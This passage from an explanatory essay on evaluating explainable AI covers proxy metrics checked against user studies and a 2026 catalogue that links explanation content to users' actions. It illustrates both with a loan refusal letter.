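Others point to deep learning, where methods worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became more accurate on shared tests, while explainability has no comparable measure. This is their best argument, and the history of sparse autoencoders supports it. Researchers only learned how sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes for detecting harmful requests when they tried both on that task.

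The paper suggests a compromise between expensive user studies and computed scores that may have no practical value. Researchers would first test whether a computed score predicts how well people do a specific task. If it does, they could use the score in place of most user studies of that task. For example, the lender might find that analysts catch more faulty records when explanations are stable. It could then compare new explanation methods for this job by their stability, and run an occasional user study to check that the link still holds. Researchers should not assume such a link, because standard scores failed to predict which explanations people found clear in the study of fraud analysts.

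Moshkovitz and colleagues let a project begin with a definition, a desired property or a practical need, as long as these eventually fit together. This is more flexible than the seven guidelines and suits a research group developing one method for many uses. A lender building a single system has more reason to begin with its goals.

### Testing whether explanations lead to action

A person can understand a faithful explanation and still not know what to do next. Moshkovitz and colleagues count this among the field's four main problems, and argue that designers should specify what each reader can change after reading an explanation. The person affected by a decision can repay a debt or ask for a review, while the engineer can correct records and retrain the model. An explanation that identifies a faulty training setting gives the affected person nothing to act on.

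*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) offers a way to test such a system. The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI system's advice, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. They looked at a realistic but non-working screen and described what information they would want and what they would do with it.

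The researchers used these interviews to compile a catalogue that links 12 categories of information to 60 actions. The actions fall into three groups: those within the system, such as opening a patient's record; those outside it, such as telephoning a pharmacist; and changes in a person's beliefs or choices. A team can use the catalogue to write down which action it expects each piece of information to support, then observe whether people take that action.

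For A's letter, the lender's list could look like this:

| Information in the letter | Expected action | Observation that would count against the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The lender used only income, debts and district | A checks these three for errors | Readers try to correct information that the lender never used |
| The district counted against A | A considers asking for a review | Readers do not realise that they can question this |
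| The lender would approve the loan at debts of €12,500 | A works out what to repay before applying again | Readers name the wrong amount |

Testing what readers understood from the letter is more precise than asking whether it was useful. If most readers name the right amount but do not realise they can ask for a review, the team knows to improve the sentence about reviews.

The catalogue records what 14 people expected to do when shown a screen they could not interact with. At work, a doctor who intends to call a pharmacist may not have time. The catalogue also comes from professionals who use AI advice to make decisions about others. In Mansi and colleagues' terms, patients and loan applicants are stakeholders whom such decisions affect. The lender would have to interview applicants before assuming that the catalogue applies to them.

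Counting changes of belief as actions also brings back an old problem, because a persuasive but false explanation could change beliefs too. When the researchers asked one doctor what actions the information would lead to, the doctor expected to trust the application more. That matters to a designer, but the lender should record such changes separately from actions whose results it can check.

A loan refusal letter is not always better when more readers act on it. A reader may understand the letter perfectly and decide that the loan is not worth another application. A fair test would give readers a goal, such as contesting the refusal, and measure whether the letter enables them to achieve it. The team would still need to test the explanation's fidelity to the system first, because readers may also act on a false explanation, for example by repaying the wrong debt.
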